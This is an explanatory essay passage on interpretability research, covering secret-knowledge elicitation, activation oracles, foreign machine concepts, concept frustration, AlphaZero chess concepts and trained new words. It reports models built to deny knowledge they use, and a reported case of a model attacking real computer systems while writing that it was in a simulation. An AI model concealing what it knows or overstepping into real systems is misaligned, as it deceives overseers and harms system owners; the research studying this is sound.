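Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, created models that used a piece of knowledge but denied having it. Some gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. Others adapted their replies to the user's gender while claiming not to know it.

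In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used these models to test a new kind of reporter called an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. They trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after a passage. None of the training activations came from models with planted secrets.

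The oracle named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. On a third set of models, which followed coded instructions without revealing them, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best method that didn't examine internals on only two of the three sets. In one such method, researchers started a sentence such as "The secret is" and let the model finish it.

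Training an oracle further on the models of interest does not always make it better at reading them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle trained on activations from models with secret words can develop blind spots for particular concepts. Someone who relied on it could mistake its failure to report a concept for evidence that the concept was absent.

In all these tests, the secret is something people have a word for. The Othello network is closer to having a foreign ontology, because it stores "mine" and "theirs", and to get "black" a reporter has to combine these with whose turn it is. But people can label every Othello board correctly, so a direct translator and a simulator of a competent human player would give the same answers. To tell them apart, an experiment would need a network that doesn't store the answer in human terms, and positions that its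 labellers misjudge but its designers can check.

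## What can be done with distinctions for which people have no concept?

People can already describe a secret word or the colour of an Othello disc. Pierucci and colleagues argue that a large language model may also represent and use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. They call these xeno-representations, from the Greek word for "foreign".

Anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand what a mermaid is, so a new combination of familiar concepts doesn't count as a distinction for which people have no concept. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a possible example, a single feature inside a network that responds to a deceptive promise, to chords that seem to lead to an ending but don't, to an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and to a late step that changes a computer program's result. A person might call all of these "violated expectations",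 but the feature could be responding to a more exact relation that this phrase only approximates.

All their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. They argue that the lack of real ones is weak evidence against the idea, because researchers usually judge even methods that need no labels by whether people can name the results.

They expect such distinctions to be more likely in AI systems that learn to cooperate with one another. A message between two such systems only has to carry what the receiver needs for their task. In one study they cite, systems that had learned to communicate in human language drifted away from it when researchers rewarded them only for success at a task.

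### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can say how to find it, reproduce the conditions that activate it, and change it with stable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say in human terms which distinction it makes. Researchers could therefore label a representation with a serial number and study it without knowing what it means.

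To find candidates, Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structures that meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find the structure reliably across many inputs.
- Changing it affects the network's later computation or its behaviour.
- Attempts to describe it give weak or inconsistent results, although the structure itself is stable.

The second condition calls for an intervention. Let x be the value of the candidate and Y some measurable outcome. The candidate matters if

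P(Y | do(x + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(x)),

where "do" means that researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. The outcome need not be meaningful to people. It could be the chance that the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a".

Such a broad search will turn up many coincidences. If researchers test 1,000 candidates against 100 outcomes each, about 5,000 of the 100,000 comparisons will pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend testing promising candidates again on new data and comparing their effects with those of random changes of the same size.

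The three conditions can't show that a representation is beyond human understanding. The direction for "mine" and "theirs" in the Othello network would have met all three for a researcher who classified pieces only as black or white, because the colour it seemed to stand for changed every turn. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a candidate may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation.

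A mixture of familiar concepts could also be mistaken for a foreign one. For example, a direction might combine "written in French" with "part of a contract". Moving along it would reliably make both properties more likely, but no single label would fit the texts that activated it. Before calling a candidate foreign, researchers would need to check whether a few known directions together have the same effects.

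### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that the possible distinctions inside a network outnumber the possible descriptions. They treat a property as a set of internal states, much as the partition model treats a concept as a set of world states. A description is a finite string of symbols, which may be words, mathematics or computer code.

If there are infinitely many internal states, some properties of those states have no finite description. We can list all finite strings, shortest first, with strings of equal length in alphabetical order, so we can also list the properties they describe as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. We can then choose a different state zᵢ for each Pᵢ. The property of being a zᵢ that lacks Pᵢ differs from P₁ on z₁, from P₂ on z₂, and so on, so no finite string describes it.

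Real networks store numbers with finite precision, so they have finitely many states, and one could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it. The difficulty is the length of the description. For example, the 30,000 oil prices between $0 and $300 can be grouped into 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰ different sets. There are fewer than 2²⁹⁹⁹⁰ strings of under 29,990 bits, so fewer than one set in 1,000 has a description that short. For nearly all sets, no description is much shorter than a list of 30,000 yes-or-no answers, one for each price.

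This doesn't show that any trained network uses an indescribable property. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this, since most of the sets they count are arbitrary and training realises only a few of them. They write that whether a network uses distinctions outside human concepts is an empirical question.

The argument is even weaker under its own definition of a description, which includes computer code. Any distinction a trained network computes can be described by a program that runs the network and reports the result. That program may contain billions of numbers, but it is finite. The argument is also not specific to AI, because it shows equally well that some sets of points on a ruler have no finite description.

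People can also have a description of a distinction without having the concept, since nobody would understand a distinction by reading billions of numbers. In practice, people need a description that is short enough to learn and accurate enough to use, and counting sets can't show whether they can find one.

### Concept frustration

A missing concept may be detectable through its effect on familiar ones. Parisini and colleagues call a hidden concept "frustrating" if it makes the relations between known concepts inconsistent with what people expect.

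In the paper's example, people who think the Earth is flat describe each location by its distances from the North and South Poles. They expect one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But the Earth is round, and the paper measures both distances along a sphere at the traveller's depth, so a traveller who descends gets closer to both poles. If the Earth's radius is 1, a point on the equator is 1.57 from each pole at the surface and 0.79 from each pole halfway to the centre. Depth explains the change, but it is not one of the concepts these people use.

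To detect such cases in a neural network, Parisini and colleagues train a concept bottleneck model. This model first predicts a set of human concepts from the network's activations, then uses only those predictions to answer a question. It thereby learns a direction for each known concept. A sparse autoencoder supplies other directions from the same activations without using labels. Two known concepts and one of these other directions are frustrated if

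sign(Z₁₂) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂),

where Z₁₂ is the similarity between the known concepts' directions, and S₁ and S₂ are the similarities of each to the other direction. All similarities lie between −1 and 1. In the intended round-Earth case, all three are negative. S₁ × S₂ is then positive, which suggests that the known concepts should rise and fall together, but Z₁₂ is negative.

The strength of the conflict is the size of S₁ × S₂ for the direction that produces the largest conflict. For example, if three directions in a plane point 120 degrees away from one another, each pair has an ordinary similarity of −0.5, so the strength is 0.25. The three relations are logically consistent, since all of them hold in this example, and they conflict only with the expectation that two things opposed to the same third thing should be similar.

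Parisini and colleagues replace ordinary angles with a task-aligned measure, which gives more weight to changes in the activations that affect a classifier's answer. They average p(1 − p)ggᵀ over inputs for which the classifier's answer is uncertain, where p is the classifier's probability of "yes" and g is the direction in which its score rises fastest. Averaging is essential because, for a single input, only movement along g counts, so every similarity is 1 or −1 and the signs can never conflict.

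Parisini and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated treasure hunt. Lists of 64 numbers encoded a treasure's position, and the models had to determine whether it lay within a certain distance. They ran 50 simulations on a round Earth and 50 on a flat one, where depth has no effect on the distances to the poles. The task-aligned score was higher on the round Earth (p = 0.0054). A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the geometry had no effect. A score based on ordinary Euclidean angles showed no significant difference (p = 0.118).

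The result is weaker than the first p-value suggests. Parisini and colleagues tried five definitions of "unsure" on this same comparison and chose the one with the strongest effect, although they report similar results for the others. A p-value of 0.118 also doesn't show that Euclidean angles contain no information about frustration.

Another problem with the simulated round Earth is that the two distances have a weak positive correlation across all the points, about 0.14, but the example requires a negative one. The correlation is positive because the points' depths are spread evenly from the surface to the centre, and both distances shrink with depth. One distance increases as the other decreases only among points at the same depth. The score uses learned directions instead of these correlations, but it is unclear whether it was detecting the intended conflict.

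A second set of simulations avoids this problem by fixing the correlations directly. Across 600 artificial datasets, the task-aligned score was higher when hidden concepts conflicted with the known ones than when they were unrelated or consistent (p < 0.0001). The Euclidean score did not reliably detect the difference.

These simulations also showed a cost of leaving a frustrating concept out. The concept bottleneck model was less accurate in the conflicting case than in the consistent one, whereas an unrestricted network did about equally well in both. For this kind of data, Parisini and colleagues prove that the best possible accuracy from the known concepts alone is

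½ + (1/π) arctan √((T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / U).

Here T₁ is the useful information in the known concepts, T₃ is the part of the hidden concepts' information that one can recover from the known ones, and U is everything that remains unpredictable. T₂ is positive if the two sources of information reinforce each other and negative if they interfere. Suppose T₁ is 3, T₃ is 1 and U is 2. The best accuracy is then 83% if T₂ is 1, but only 75% if T₂ is −1.

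Parisini and colleagues then ran two experiments on real data. In the language experiment, models had to recognise sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines. The known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, which tend to exclude each other, and the hidden concept was the intensity of sentiment, which rises with both. In the vision experiment, models had to tell gulls from terns in 887 photographs. The known concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape, which tended to occur together, and the hidden concept was a solid wing pattern, which was positively correlated with white upperparts but negatively correlated with the gull-like shape.

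In both experiments, frustration between the two known concepts was lower when the concept bottleneck model also learned the hidden one. The p-value was 0.0488 each time, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. It came from ten rounds of training on overlapping parts of the data, so the ten results aren't independent.

The researchers also chose the hidden concepts in advance, and people have words for all of them. The experiments therefore test whether supplying a known missing concept reduces the conflict. With an unknown concept, a high score could be a sign that something was missing, but people would still have to work out what it was.

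### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a way to test whether people can learn a concept that a network developed by itself. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many of the program's representations nevertheless corresponded to human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players lacked.

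Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept is a direction v in the network's activations that explains why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it moves. Let zₜ⁺ be the activations after t moves of the continuation it prefers, and zₜ⁻ those after t moves of a worse one. They searched for a v with few non-zero entries such that v·zₜ⁺ is higher than v·zₜ⁻ at every step. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. To favour advanced concepts, they used positions on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed.

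They then kept only the concepts that another network could learn. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. This requirement alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Students trained on examples of a concept improved faster on new examples of it than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

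The last filter, for novelty, kept a concept only if Schut and colleagues could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1%. Of 1,000 original candidates, about 17 would survive both filters. A direction that passes the novelty filter is less typical of recorded human play, but some human players may still have the idea.

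Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
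|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper reports a gain of 6% for the fourth player, but the counts give about 9 percentage points.) Together, the players went from 25% correct to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But the changes varied enough between concepts that the standard error, calculated the usual way, would be at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the reported error suggests.

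There was also no comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general instead of learning particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with such experienced players. They present the study as a proof of concept.

One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the black king, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made a queen sacrifice worthwhile a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards. Schut and colleagues could describe the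 concept only roughly, and concede that it is not obvious what its examples have in common.

A chess player can see the whole board, so the grandmasters could already distinguish every position from every other. In the partition model, any concept AlphaZero could have about the current position is a union of such positions, so the grandmasters had that concept too. They lacked a reason to group those particular positions together. Chess is a favourable case because studying examples would not be enough if a network's concept depended on differences that people can't perceive.

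### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples without a name for what they were learning. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and AI systems need new words for the concepts they don't share. A good word is specific enough to be informative but general enough to be used often. Both the fairly precise "doomscroll" and the vaguer "vibe" have proved useful.

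Hewitt and colleagues argue that new words are useful even if a longer description could always replace them, because the description would be awkward to use. Without the word "house", we would have to describe one each time, and we couldn't easily form words such as "houseboat". They also think a new word helps researchers avoid wishful interpretation. Researchers who find a feature that roughly tracks positive and negative opinions might assume it matches the human concept if they call it "sentiment". They could use a label such as "sentiment-M", with M for "machine", as a reminder that it may not.

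Hewitt and colleagues create a word by adding it to a language model's vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. They trained one word to control the length of responses and another to make responses more varied, using examples of preferred and rejected answers. Both words convey human concepts to the model. A third word stands for the model's own idea of a good response, and people can study that idea by asking the model for responses that fit the word.

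A model can use a word for such a distinction consistently without people understanding it. A fair test of understanding would be whether someone who had studied a set of examples could predict which of two new responses the model would rate as better.

The model may also be able to explain the word. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) trained new words and then asked the model questions such as what kinds of responses a word describes. Some questions produced nothing useful, so Google's Gemini model summarised the answers. One word made the model give incorrect answers, and the model's description of the word mentioned this, even though the word's list of numbers had started as a copy of the one for the unrelated word "single".

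The new words also worked well in combination. Researchers asked for responses that fitted up to three concepts at once, which they called "short", "numerical" and "likely". The trained words produced such responses more often than a few examples in the prompt did, especially when "likely" was one of the concepts.

In these tests, the researchers knew what each word should do because they had chosen its training examples. They would need another way to check a description of one of the model's own concepts. They could replace the word with the description and see whether the model behaved the same. If the description left something out, the model's responses should differ.

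A plausible description isn't enough. Pierucci and colleagues recount an investigation by Anthropic into models that attacked real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulated. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it had reached the real internet. Making the evidence clearer did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed solely from what it wrote.

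### Approximating, learning or measuring

People who lack a concept for a distinction can approximate it with concepts they have, learn it, or rely on an instrument that detects it. We can compare the drawbacks of these options using the oil example. Suppose the dollar agent must sell exactly when the price is "¥500 to ¥700" ($75 to $105), and all prices are equally likely.

With the inner translation, "$80 to $100", the agent misses a third of the right prices. With the outer translation, "$70 to $110", a quarter of the prices at which it sells are wrong. Learning the two missing boundaries can remove both errors.

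The agent could also buy the sealed machine and sell whenever the machine displays either of the two symbols for yuan cells in that range. This works perfectly even if the agent doesn't understand the yuan scale at all. But if a fault moved the machine's boundaries by a dollar, the agent would have no concept of its own for detecting the error.

| Response | Main cost | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
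| approximate it with existing concepts | errors wherever the approximation and the original differ | count those errors on cases that the network has classified |
| name it and learn it | time, good examples and a learner who is close to understanding it | test the learner on new cases, against people who studied unrelated examples |
| detect it with an instrument | dependence on a device whose users can't tell why it works | test its predictions and the effects of interventions on new data, and repeat the tests when conditions change |

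Pierucci and colleagues think people may sometimes have to control advanced AI systems before they understand them. An instrument that reliably warned of dangerous behaviour would be useful even if nobody could say what it was detecting. They still hope for understanding later, and describe a sequence of locating a representation, measuring its effects and relations, and then partially translating it.

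The responses can support one another. An instrument can help collect examples that teach people a concept, as the directions in AlphaZero were used to collect the chess puzzles. People who have learned the concept can then spot some of the instrument's mistakes.

All these checks work only where people can find out what happened. Grandmasters can play on from a position to see who wins, and a trader can look up the price, but nobody could test an instrument on the diamond vault's undetectable thefts.
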